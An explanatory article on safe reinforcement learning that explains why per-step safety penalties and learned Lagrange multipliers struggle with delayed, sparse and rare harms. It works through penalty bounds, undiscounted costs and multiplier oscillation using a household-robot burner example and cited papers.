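# Delayed and sparse safety costs in long-horizon reinforcement learning, and why per-step penalties fail

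## What are safety costs, per-step penalties and learned multipliers?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also avoid doing harm, after training and preferably during it. The usual method is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time harm occurs, with an automatic rule that raises or lowers the penalty until harm is infrequent enough. This works tolerably when harm directly follows the action that caused it, as when a robot drives into a vase, but much less well when harm comes hundreds of steps after its cause or in one run out of thousands.

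### Rewards, returns and critics

At each step, an agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and chooses an action, which leads to a reward and a new state. One run of the task from start to end is an episode. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

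The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most algorithms multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its original value. An agent that earns 1 on each of 500 steps has an undiscounted return of 500 and a discounted return of about 99, of which 63 comes from the first 100 steps. Discounting keeps the return finite in endless tasks and makes it less noisy in finite ones, but it also gives little weight to distant consequences, including harmful ones.

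Learning would be slow if an algorithm had to wait until the end of every episode to judge an action, so most algorithms also train a critic, a learned function that predicts the return from a state, or from a state and an action. The critic learns by comparing its predictions at neighbouring steps. Suppose it predicts a return of 60 at one step, and the next step brings a reward of 1 and a prediction of 62. With a discount factor of 0.99, the earlier prediction should have been 1 + 0.99 × 62, or about 62.4, so training moves it towards that value. Information about a late event reaches early steps through a chain of such corrections. Training also makes the policy more likely to choose actions with a positive advantage, meaning actions whose predicted return is higher than the policy's average in that state.

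### Costs and budgets

A safety cost is a number that the environment records when harm occurs, separately from the task reward, which may not reflect the harm. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, presents Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. The cost in these tasks is 1 on any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a marked hazard or touching a fragile vase, and 0 on every other step.

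Ray and colleagues argue against simply giving collisions a fixed negative reward, because nobody can check in advance which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. They also argue that even a fixed penalty that ends in a safe policy does not ensure safety during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly and paying the fines. The alternative is to set an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine until the car meets it.

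The formal version of that alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which goes back to work by Eitan Altman in the 1990s. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it for any number of costs. With a single cost the problem is:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected return, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and the budget d is the largest expected total cost allowed. "Expected" means averaged over chance in the environment and in the policy's choices. The survey discounts costs in the same way as rewards. Ray and colleagues don't discount them, so their d is the average number of unsafe steps allowed per episode. In a Safety Gym episode of 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 allows the robot to be in contact with hazards for 2.5% of the steps on average.

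### A burner left on

In this invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a household robot with a camera performs a 500-step task. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99. At step 40, the robot can save five steps, worth at most 5 units of reward, by walking away from a lit burner instead of turning it off. If a fire follows, it starts at step 340, and the environment records a safety cost of 1 on that step while the reward continues as before. In the certain version of the example, leaving the burner on always leads to a fire. In the rare version, a robot that leaves it on every time has a fire in 1 of 1,000 episodes.

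With a budget of d = 0.01 and undiscounted costs, the robot in the certain version may leave the burner on in at most 1 in 100 episodes. The policy with the highest reward within this budget leaves the burner on at random with probability 0.01. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy for a CMDP can be random.

In the rare version, the same budget forbids nothing, because even a robot that always leaves the burner on has an expected cost of 0.001, a tenth of what the constraint allows. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a limit on expected cost ensures compliance only on average, so severe events in the tail of the distribution can still occur. A designer can assign a much larger cost to a fire, or lower d, but choosing either number sensibly requires some idea of how often fires happen.

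### The multiplier, and why it amounts to a per-step penalty

Algorithms rarely attack the constrained problem head on. They fold the constraint into the objective with a weight λ, the multiplier, which gives an expression known as the Lagrangian:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training searches for the policy that maximizes this expression and the multiplier λ that minimizes it. If a policy's expected cost exceeds the budget, J_C − d is positive and increasing λ lowers the expression without limit, so that policy cannot be a solution. If the expected cost is below the budget, the expression is smallest at λ = 0, where the constraint term disappears. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) describes solving this min-max problem as the typical way to solve a CMDP.

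Now hold λ fixed. The term λd is the same for every policy, so it has no influence on which policy is best. What remains is J_R − λJ_C, and since both parts are sums over the same steps with the same discounting, they merge into one:

J_R − λJ_C = E[Σ γ^t (r_t − λc_t)]

where r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost on step t, and E stands for the expectation. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc in place of the reward. In other words, for a fixed λ the Lagrangian is a per-step penalty: the safety cost of a step, times a weight, subtracted from that step's reward. The practical appeal is considerable. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out, any method for unconstrained problems will run on the altered reward while λ changes alongside it.

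The penalty lowers the reward only on the step that carries the cost, which is step 340 for the burner. It doesn't change the reward at step 40, where the robot chose to leave the burner on, or at the 299 steps in between. To discourage that choice, the penalty's effect has to propagate back from step 340 through the critic, and discounting shrinks it along the way.

The learned part is the rule for λ. After each batch of episodes the algorithm averages the total cost per episode, compares it with the budget, and sets:

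λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a small step size. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, calls the multiplier a learned price of violating the constraint: above budget the price rises, below budget it falls, and it never becomes negative, since a negative price would pay the agent for doing harm. In the certain version of the burner example, with η = 0.05 and a robot that always takes the shortcut, each update adds 0.05 × (1 − 0.01), or 0.0495. Once the robot always turns the burner off, each update takes away only 0.0005.

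The rule is a gradient descent step. For each λ, the best policy attains the highest possible value of the Lagrangian. The slope of that value with respect to λ is d − J_C, so adding a positive multiple of J_C − d to λ moves λ in the direction that lowers the value. This slope is exact only if J_C is the cost of the best policy for the current λ. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that in practice each update only partly optimises the policy, so λ can drift away from its ideal value even after a good initial choice.

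*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* states that this procedure converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data, because CMDPs have a zero duality gap, meaning that the final value is the same whether one optimises over policies or multipliers first. Getting close to that limit takes a great deal of data when the event that matters occurs once in 1,000 episodes. The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour during training. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, report that the method often violates its constraints in this period, since the current λ may favour an unsafe policy at any given moment.

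The burner example shows one reason λ is hard to settle. If we ignore discounting, the five saved steps are worth 5 units, so the shortcut is always worthwhile when λ is below 5 and never worthwhile when λ is above 5. No fixed penalty makes taking the shortcut in 1 episode of 100 the single best policy. The multiplier therefore has to stay near 5, and in practice it tends to oscillate.

### Two critics and two ways of counting

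Implementations differ in how the cost enters the policy update. One option is to train a single critic on r − λc. Stooke and colleagues train separate reward and cost critics, because λ may change quickly and each change would make a combined critic out of date. The policy update then uses an action's reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage.

Bista gives an example of a drone that relays network traffic, where the cost is excess latency and λ is 4. Flying to a crowded spot at high power has a reward advantage of 5.2 and a cost advantage of 1.4, so its score is 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4. Hovering with a moderate allocation has advantages of 2.8 and 0.2, so it ranks higher, with a score of 2.0, despite its lower reward advantage. This ranking depends on the accuracy of the 1.4 estimate, which comes from the cost critic. The multiplier is a single number for the whole policy, so it sets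 how heavily harm is weighted but doesn't identify which action caused it.

The policy and the multiplier may also use different cost totals. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the critic learns a discounted penalty, which the paper treats as a guide for the policy, while the update of λ uses the original constraint, measured on sampled episodes. Stooke and colleagues likewise update the multiplier with the episode's undiscounted cost. The difference matters little for hazards that incur their cost at once, but it matters a lot for the burner. The fire adds its full cost of 1 to the total used to update λ, but only 0.99^300, about 0.05, to the cost critic's prediction at step 40, even if that prediction is perfect.

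When hazards are immediate, a learned multiplier reduces costs above the budget but also lowers return. Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 Safety Gym environments using PPO, a widely used policy-training algorithm, with and without a learned multiplier. Relative to plain PPO, the multiplier cut the average cost above the budget to 2.6% and the average return to 24%. Every cost in those environments occurs at the step of the unsafe contact, so the experiments didn't test delayed harms, such as a fire that starts 300 steps after the action that caused it.

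### Delayed, sparse and rare

Descriptions of hard safety problems tend to conflate three properties. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly criticizes the literature for often confusing sparse rewards with delayed ones.

A cost is delayed when many steps separate the action that causes the harm from the recorded cost. The delay, H, is the number of those steps, and for the burner H = 300. Delay is independent of how often costs occur. For example, suppose each watering by an irrigation controller adds salt to the soil, and the damage appears 300 steps later. The controller then incurs a cost on nearly every step of every episode, but each cost results from a decision made 300 steps earlier.

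A sparse cost is zero on almost every step. If a robot drops one glass in every episode and the cost falls on the step of the drop, the cost is sparse but neither delayed nor rare. Real training sets can be similar. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) defines a cost that is 1 at the first unsafe step of an episode and 0 everywhere else, modelled on a supervisor who presses a stop button. Its highway data come partly from aggressive drivers who crash often, so the data contain many crashes, each with a single non-zero cost.

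A rare catastrophe is a severe harm that occurs in a very small share of episodes. The catastrophe itself is sparse, but the cost signal around it can be dense. For example, a robot arm might record a little wear on every step and, in 1 episode of 1,000, snap a joint at the moment of overload. The signal is dense and the cause is immediate, but the break is difficult to handle because it is seldom observed and the cost of wear easily obscures it in an average.

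The cost is delayed and sparse in the certain version of the burner example, and delayed, sparse and rare in the rare version. The survey offers a measure of how much knowing the action improves a forecast of the outcome, which helps to separate rarity from delay. (Formally, it is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of returns given the state and action and the distribution given the state alone, maximized over policies.) Suppose the robot leaves the burner on half the time, and the outcome is either fire or no fire. In the certain version, knowing what the robot did at step 40 is enough to predict the outcome with certainty, which gives one bit of information. In the rare version, the same knowledge gives about 0.0005 bits. Both figures would be the same if the fire started at step 41, because the calculation doesn't include the delay.

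The survey also divides delayed effects by how much the actions in between matter. Sometimes the early action is useful only if the right later actions follow, as when an agent picks up a key and must still find the door. In other cases the later actions hardly matter, and the learner has to ignore them. The burner is an example of the second kind. There are 299 steps of housework between the cause and the fire, and methods that assign credit by closeness in time will tend to attribute the fire to the housework.

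Control engineers use "delay" differently, to mean that observations arrive late or commands take effect late because communication or motors are slow. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey of that field, suggests that constraints on cumulative cost are a natural way to handle late feedback. A total over the whole episode does count a fire at step 340 just as it counts one at step 41, but it doesn't identify which of the preceding steps caused the fire.

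## How large must a penalty be when the harm comes many steps later?

With γ = 0.99, discounting removes 95% of the penalty for a fire that starts 300 steps after the decision that caused it. A natural response is to increase the penalty. In deterministic tasks, we can calculate a penalty that is large enough, and it grows exponentially with the delay.

### The bound, step by step

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet harmful but every course of action from it leads to harm. Their example is a car going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. Their central assumption is that harm follows within H steps of entering such a state. In the version of the burner example where harm is certain, every state from step 41 to step 339 is irrecoverable, and H = 300.

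Suppose every reward lies between r_min and r_max. Once harm occurs, the task reward stops and the agent receives −C on every step from then on. The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one to find a C large enough that every safe action beats every unsafe one.

At best, an unsafe action brings r_max on each of the first H steps and −C on each step after that. With discounting, the total is:

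[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leaves open at least one course that never leads to harm. At worst that course pays r_min on every step, for a total of r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore certain to win if:

r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min

Solving for C gives the bound:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards from 0 to 1, the right-hand side is 1/γ^H − 1. The table gives its value for γ = 0.99. The last column gives the single penalty at the moment of harm that is equivalent to an endless penalty of C per step. It equals C/(1 − γ), or 100C.

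| Delay H | Weight left at the decision, γ^H | Threshold for C, charged on every later step | Equivalent single payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 300 (the burner) | 0.049 | 19 | 1,939 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

The required penalty grows with H because the bound divides by γ^H, which halves about every 69 steps. Thomas and colleagues tested an algorithm built on this bound, but only with H = 10, where discounting has little effect.

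The threshold can also be negative. With rewards between 0.5 and 1 and H = 10, it is about −0.45, so no penalty is needed, because losing all later reward is enough to deter the agent from harm. In the burner example, reward continues after the fire, so this deterrent is absent. An unsafe course could then earn up to 100 in total, and the single penalty has to exceed 100/0.049, or about 2,040.

### A finite penalty exists if harm comes within a bounded time

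Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a more general result, also for systems without chance. They call a state viable if some policy can avoid harm from it forever. Let T be the longest time that can pass between entering an unviable state and the harm, and let p be a penalty that the agent pays once, when the harm occurs. In discrete time, the threshold is:

p* = [R_U(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_low] / γ^T

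R_U is the highest reward available in an unviable state. R_out is the highest reward for any action that leaves the viable set or occurs outside it, and R_in is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside. V_low is the best harmless policy's lowest return over all viable starting states. The bracket is therefore the most an agent could gain by heading for harm minus the least it could earn by staying safe. Dividing by γ^T makes up for discounting, as in the first bound.

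For any penalty above p*, every optimal policy avoids harm wherever harm is avoidable and earns as much as any harmless policy can. In theory, then, raising the penalty further doesn't make the optimal policies worse. The threshold p* is finite whenever T is, but Massiani and colleagues warn that it can be extremely large if the agent is short-sighted relative to the time until failure. The theorem applies only when the harm budget is zero. They show that if the constraint allows some harm, there may be no penalty for which every optimal policy both respects the constraint and earns as much reward as the constraint permits.

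The two results agree almost exactly. With rewards from 0 to 1, the least favourable values for every term, and T = 299 (the time from step 41 to the fire), p* is 1,940. This is one more than the table's figure because this version also counts a reward on the step when the harm occurs.

One of the paper's examples is a robot on a shelf, with a badly designed reward. The robot loses 1 unit per second until it reaches the far end, which is 5 seconds away from the edge. If it drives off the edge, it gains 1 unit per second while it falls, and then it breaks. Time is continuous, and a reward t seconds away has weight e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ makes the robot more far-sighted. With τ = 1, the penalty for breaking must be at least 4.4 to deter the robot from driving off if the fall lasts one second, and at least 295 if it lasts five.

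Looking further ahead lowers the threshold only up to a point. For the one-second fall, the threshold drops from 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.3 at τ = 2, then rises towards 6 as τ grows further. A robot that looks further ahead gives more weight to the penalty, but also to the five unpleasant seconds it must go through to stay safe.

### The thresholds are sufficient, not necessary

The formula gives the smallest penalty that works in the shelf example, but it usually gives a larger penalty than necessary. In the burner example, the shortcut is worth at most 5 units, or 4.9 after discounting, and the fire's penalty is only 4.9% of its full size when discounted back to step 40. A penalty just over 100 is therefore enough, but the general bound for continuing rewards requires 2,040. The bound is twenty times too high because it assumes that the careless robot earns the maximum on every step and the careful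 robot earns nothing.

The reward function can matter as much as the delay. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If the only reward is for reaching the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite also earns reward for being near the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111. If the reward is instead reduced for high speed and thruster use, the penalty has to be 136.

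They also conclude from the exponential that if one unviable state leads to another, penalising the first is better. Suppose smoke always appeared at step 140, two hundred steps before the fire. Penalising the smoke instead would reduce the delay to 100 steps and the table's single penalty from 1,939 to 173. This works only if somebody knows that the smoke is a reliable sign of fire.

### When safe actions carry some risk

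Both proofs assume that an action in a given state always has the same result. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch but do not test an extension to uncertain outcomes. An action now counts as safe if some later policy keeps the probability of ever causing harm below p (here a probability, not the penalty in the previous theorem). They call every other action unsafe and assume it leads to harm within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next.

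The worst case for a safe action now includes harm, possibly at once and therefore without any discount. The penalty lowers both sides of the comparison: by up to pC/(1 − γ) for the safe action and by at least qγ^H C/(1 − γ) for the unsafe one. Raising C favours the safe action only if qγ^H is greater than p. In that case the main condition is:

C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min] / (qγ^H − p)

With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99, a 1% risk of harm for safe actions (p = 0.01) and certain harm for unsafe ones (q = 1), the threshold for C is 24 at a delay of 300 steps and about 1,150 at 450. Beyond 458 steps, γ^H falls below 0.01 and no value of C satisfies the condition.

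This limit is real, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose that turning off the burner carries a 1% risk of scalding somebody immediately, that leaving it on always causes a fire 500 steps later, and that both harms have a cost of 1. The discounted cost is 0.01 for turning it off and 0.0066 for leaving it on, so even a perfectly accurate cost critic would rate the certain fire as safer. Increasing the multiplier scales both costs equally, which only strengthens the agent's preference for the fire.

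The appendix also says that q must be at most p. If that is right, qγ^H is always below p and the condition can never hold. The appendix's final formula would still give a penalty, because its derivation divides by qγ^H − p as if that were positive, but that penalty would guarantee nothing. The remark is correct if some action has a risk of exactly p, since the probability of harm within H steps of that action is at most p if the agent continues as safely as possible. It is too strong if there is a gap, with every action's risk either below p or far above it, as in the example with p = 0.01 and q = 1. The extension is therefore useful only in environments with such a gap, and even there only up to a limited delay.

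### Why not simply choose a huge penalty?

The theorem on finite penalties describes optimal policies but not how hard they are to learn. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to cross a small grid to a goal without entering lava, with a quarter of its moves replaced by random ones. They varied the penalty for lava from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced policies that still ended in the lava, while large ones lengthened training. Thomas and colleagues found the same trade-off with simulated robots, where a larger C led to fewer violations but slower learning of the task.

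A large penalty also makes exploration harder, because an untrained agent causes harm often and so gets a very low return for nearly everything it tries. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, report that penalties made it harder for their policies to converge, partly because rewards were very negative early in training. They therefore introduced the penalties only after the agent could reach its goals.

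Massiani and colleagues describe a second danger, poor conditioning, in which the numbers in the problem differ so much in size that numerical methods work poorly. With a delay of 1,000 steps, the general bound requires a single penalty of 2.3 million. States just before the harm then have values near −2.3 million, while the choice that matters may depend on a difference of 5 units. An error of 0.001% in the large value is 23 units. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so fitting the large values can disturb its predictions for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues note that their proof does not hold for such approximations, because the values of viable and unviable states are no longer independent.

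Many current algorithms also encourage exploration by adding a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the objective. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show in *Viability of Future Actions* that with this bonus, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly, because every action keeps some probability. But if the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is the same as in the constrained solution. An operator can therefore train with the bonus and deploy a policy that always takes the most likely action.

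The sensible aim is then the smallest penalty that works. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call it the Minmax penalty: the smallest penalty for which optimal policies minimise the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards. They consider undiscounted tasks that must end, and in which harm ends the episode. Their formula for its size, apart from a minimum equal to the worst ordinary reward, is:

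(r_max − r_min) × D/K

The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of the task, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability K measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of finishing safely. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as the outcome depends more on chance. With rewards from 0 to 1 and D = 500, the formula gives 500 if K = 1, and 500,000 if K = 0.001.

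The 2023 paper presents this value as exact. In a later poster with the same title, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) say only that D and K bound the Minmax penalty, and that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Instead of the formula, their practical algorithm uses the difference between the highest and lowest state values the critic has predicted so far as the penalty. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, keep this rule and stress that it adds no settings to tune.

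In the 2023 experiments, on a Safety Gym task in which any collision ended the episode, the rule led to far fewer failures than a learned multiplier with a budget of zero, but also to a lower return. Collisions, however, follow quickly from the actions that cause them. When harm becomes unavoidable many steps before it happens, the rule could keep raising its own penalty. Just before the harm, the predicted value is close to minus the current penalty. This becomes the new lowest value, and the next penalty is larger by roughly the highest value. Without discounting, the rule doesn't limit this growth.

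None of these experiments involved a long delay. They show that oversized penalties slow learning even when the harm is immediate, but they don't measure what a penalty in the thousands or millions would do to training.

### Leaving costs undiscounted

Discounting makes the required penalty very large when harm is delayed, so an obvious alternative is to discount rewards but not costs. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, do this for processes with error states, such as a chemical plant that may explode. An error ends the episode and adds a cost of 1. The undiscounted total cost is 1 if an error occurs and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of ever reaching an error state. The reward, such as the plant's yield, keeps its own discount factor.

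Delay then drops out of the threshold. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.99, so that no policy can earn more than 100. A safe action causes harm with probability at most p, and an unsafe one with probability at least q, at any time in the future. At worst the safe action is worth −λp, and at best the unsafe one is worth 100 − λq, so the safe action wins if:

λ > 100/(q − p)

With p = 0.01 and q = 1, a multiplier of just over 101 is enough, whether the harm comes after 5 steps or 5,000. The undiscounted critic also ranks the scald and the fire correctly, with values of 0.01 and 1. Rare harm still requires a large multiplier. In the rare version of the burner example, p = 0 and q = 0.001, so the multiplier must exceed 100,000.

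If rewards are undiscounted as well, the threshold grows in proportion to the length of the task, as in the Minmax formula. Leahy and colleagues obtain a similar rule for deterministic tasks with a fixed penalty per step. The penalty for a forbidden region must exceed the step penalty multiplied by the number of steps in the longest detour the agent might need. With several grades of harm, the penalty must be multiplied by that number of steps again for each higher grade, so it again grows exponentially, this time with the number of grades. If the longest detour is 500 steps and the step penalty is 0.1, the first three grades need penalties of about 50, 25,000 and 12.5 million.

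Undiscounted costs have drawbacks too. The total must be finite, which is why Geibel and Wysotzki let an error end the episode. In an endless task with repeated small harms, the total can be infinite for every policy. Learning also becomes less stable. A discount factor below 1 guarantees that each full round of exact critic updates multiplies the critic's largest error by at most that factor. Without discounting, this guarantee disappears, and an estimation error near step 340 can reach step 40 at full size. The estimate at step 40 also includes, at full weight, every unrelated accident up to the end of the episode.

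Using two discount factors complicates the objective too. Discounted to the start of the episode, a shortcut worth 5 units is worth 3.3 if it comes at step 40 and 0.09 if it comes at step 400, while the harm it causes has a cost of 1 in both cases. With λ = 1, it is best to take the earlier shortcut and skip the later one, so the right choice depends on the time step as well as the state. Reward and cost also can't be combined into a single reward r − λc for one critic to learn. Geibel and Wysotzki note that an earlier algorithm for two discount factors requires both to be below 1. Their own method is a heuristic, and they don't claim that it converges in general when a neural network estimates the values.

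Some experiments have discounted later harms heavily. For the rival methods in their experiments, Thomas and colleagues chose the safety critic's discount factor with an existing tuning procedure. It tried only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and selected 0.5 or 0.6 on every task. At 0.6, a harm ten steps away has 0.6% of its weight, and a fire 300 steps away has practically none. The short horizon wasn't a great handicap in these tasks because the robots fell over soon after a mistake.

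A cost discount of 0.999 is a possible compromise. The fire would keep 74% of its weight at step 40, and a harm 1,000 steps away would keep 37%. The critic's errors would still be guaranteed to shrink, but each round of updates might remove only 0.1% of the largest error, compared with 1% with a discount of 0.99.

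## Why does a learned multiplier oscillate?

With a learned multiplier, the designer does not have to calculate a penalty in advance. But the multiplier λ depends on the excess cost built up over earlier updates, so it is still small when the cost first exceeds the budget and largest when the cost has just fallen back to the budget. Training therefore tends to swing between too much harm and too much caution, even when every harm immediately follows its cause.

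### The smallest case

Suppose a policy consists of a single number x, and the expected reward and the expected cost both equal x. The Lagrangian is then x − λ(x − d). Training moves x uphill on this expression, whose slope is 1 − λ, and moves λ in proportion to the excess cost:

dx/dt = 1 − λ

dλ/dt = α(x − d)

Here t counts training updates and α is the multiplier's learning rate, the step size η of the earlier update rule. The constrained problem has its solution at x = d and λ = 1, where both rates are zero. Training that starts anywhere else never settles there. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives:

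d²x/dt² = −α(x − d)

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The cost swings around the budget forever, with a period of 2π/√α updates.

Take α = 0.01 and an agent that starts well below the budget with λ = 0. Nothing restrains it, so x rises by 1 per update and crosses d while λ is still 0. Counting updates from that moment, the solution is:

x − d = 10 sin(0.1t), λ = 1 − cos(0.1t)

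The cost peaks at 10 above the budget after 16 updates, when λ has only reached 1. Because the cost is still too high, λ keeps growing, and it reaches its maximum of 2 at update 31, when the cost has already fallen back to the budget d. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost to 10 below the budget. At update 63 the cost crosses the budget again with λ = 0, and the cycle repeats. λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

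The height of the swing is 1/√α, so raising α from 0.01 to 0.04 halves both the overshoot and the period. Discrete steps enlarge the swing if x and λ change simultaneously. Each update then multiplies its height by √(1 + α), so at α = 0.01 each cycle is 37% larger than the last. The growth stops only because λ can't be negative. λ stays at 0 until the cost exceeds the budget again, and the cycle restarts from about the same point.

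### Where damping comes from

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out the general case in the late 1980s. They minimise a function f subject to g = 0. For a safe agent, f is minus the expected return, g is J_C − d, and x is the list of all the policy's weights. With the learning rate α included, the motion obeys:

x″ + A x′ + α g∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

The damping matrix A contains the second derivatives of f and g, which measure their curvature. Platt and Barr define an energy that combines the speed of the weights with the size of the constraint violation. If A is positive definite, meaning that x′ᵀAx′ is positive for every direction of motion, this energy keeps falling and a bounded system comes to rest with the constraint satisfied.

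In the smallest case, both functions are linear, so A is zero and the energy stays constant. If the reward instead has diminishing returns and equals x − ax²/2, then A = a, the equation of motion gains a friction term −a dx/dt, and the oscillations die out.

One of the paper's own tests lacked curvature, as the smallest case did. The task was to recover a grid of zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 in each row and column, from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, so the basic method oscillated without damping. Adding a quadratic penalty (c/2)g² stopped the oscillation for both a 5 × 5 and a 20 × 20 grid, with any c from 0.02 to 2. The penalty supplies curvature by adding c∇g∇gᵀ to the damping matrix A, along with a term that vanishes at the constraint. For a neural policy with thousands or millions of weights, there is no general reason for A to be positive definite, and where it is not,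 oscillations can persist or grow.

### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke and colleagues treat the same equations as a feedback control problem. A feedback controller measures an error, here the cost minus the budget, and adjusts an input, here λ. The usual update sets λ to a running sum of past errors, which engineers call integral control. A badly tuned integral controller characteristically produces a quarter-cycle lag, which Stooke and colleagues found in their training curves. To correct it, they use PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one.

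The proportional term adds β times the current excess to λ. In the smallest case, the motion becomes:

d²x/dt² = −β dx/dt − α(x − d)

So β damps the oscillation. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.2, the cost peaks at 3.7 above the budget instead of 10, then returns to d without another swing. In general, the term adds β∇g∇gᵀ to the damping matrix, which can only increase damping. Unlike the quadratic penalty, it adds no second-derivative term that might reduce damping.

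A proportional term can't replace the integral. In the smallest case, λ must equal 1 for x to stop moving, so if λ were 0.2 times the current excess, with no integral term, the cost would settle at 5 above the budget.

The derivative term adds a multiple of the latest change in cost to λ, so λ can rise before the cost reaches the budget. With a multiple of 3 in the smallest case, the cost approaches the budget at a quarter of its former speed and overshoots by 5 instead of 10. The swings still don't die out, because the term acts like extra mass rather than friction. Stooke and colleagues warn that the term may be prone to instability. Their algorithm applies it only to increases in cost, so it never resists a return to safety.

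### The Safety Gym experiments of 2020

Stooke and colleagues tested these controllers on Safety Gym robots ranging from a simple point-like one to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and costs were immediate. The ordinary multiplier produced oscillations, or an overshoot that settled slowly, in most environments. When Doggo had to find and press buttons, the cost oscillated at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term damped the swings.

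In a second Doggo task, with a budget of 50, they varied the multiplier's learning rate over a wide range. As expected from the smallest case, higher rates made the swings smaller and quicker until they disappeared, but the return also fell. In training records from the button task, the weight on the cost jumped between its extremes for much of the first 500 updates at a rate of 0.1, so the agent rarely learned from reward and cost together, which may explain the lower return. At a rate of 0.001 with a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the return remained high. A high learning rate passes sampling noise straight into λ. The smallest case has no noise in its cost measurements, so it doesn't show this loss of return.

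At learning rates below 0.1, adding a proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training in all four environments where the methods were compared this way. At higher learning rates, the integral term dominated. Each result was an average of only four runs.

Good controller settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, λ must be ten times larger to have the same effect, so a controller with unchanged settings is effectively ten times weaker. Scaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient removed most of this dependence in their tests.

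### Indifference at the right penalty

Damping matters partly because small errors in λ can have large consequences. In the smallest case, the correct value is λ = 1, where the Lagrangian x − λ(x − d) equals d for every x, so the agent has no reason to prefer a cost at the budget to one far above it.

Massiani and colleagues show the same thing with two actions. The safe action earns nothing. The unsafe action earns 1 and leads to a penalty p one step later. The discount factor is 0.1, and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. If the agent chooses the unsafe action with probability θ, the discounted risk is 0.1θ, so the best permitted choice is θ = 0.1. The penalised objective is:

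0.1 × θ × (1 − 0.1p)

With p = 10, the bracket is zero and every θ from 0 to 1 gets the same score. The correct policy is optimal, but so is one that always takes the unsafe action, at ten times the permitted risk. A 1% error in the penalty leaves only one optimal policy, which always takes the unsafe action at p = 9.9 and always takes the safe action at p = 10.1.

The same thing happens whenever the constrained optimum is random, as it often is. In an unconstrained problem, a random policy can be optimal only if the actions it mixes are equally good, so the correct penalty must make the safe and unsafe actions tie. Duality theory guarantees that one of the tied policies solves the constrained problem, but not that training will find it. Massiani and colleagues note that learning algorithms of this kind typically just rely on the assumption that the solution they reach respects the limit.

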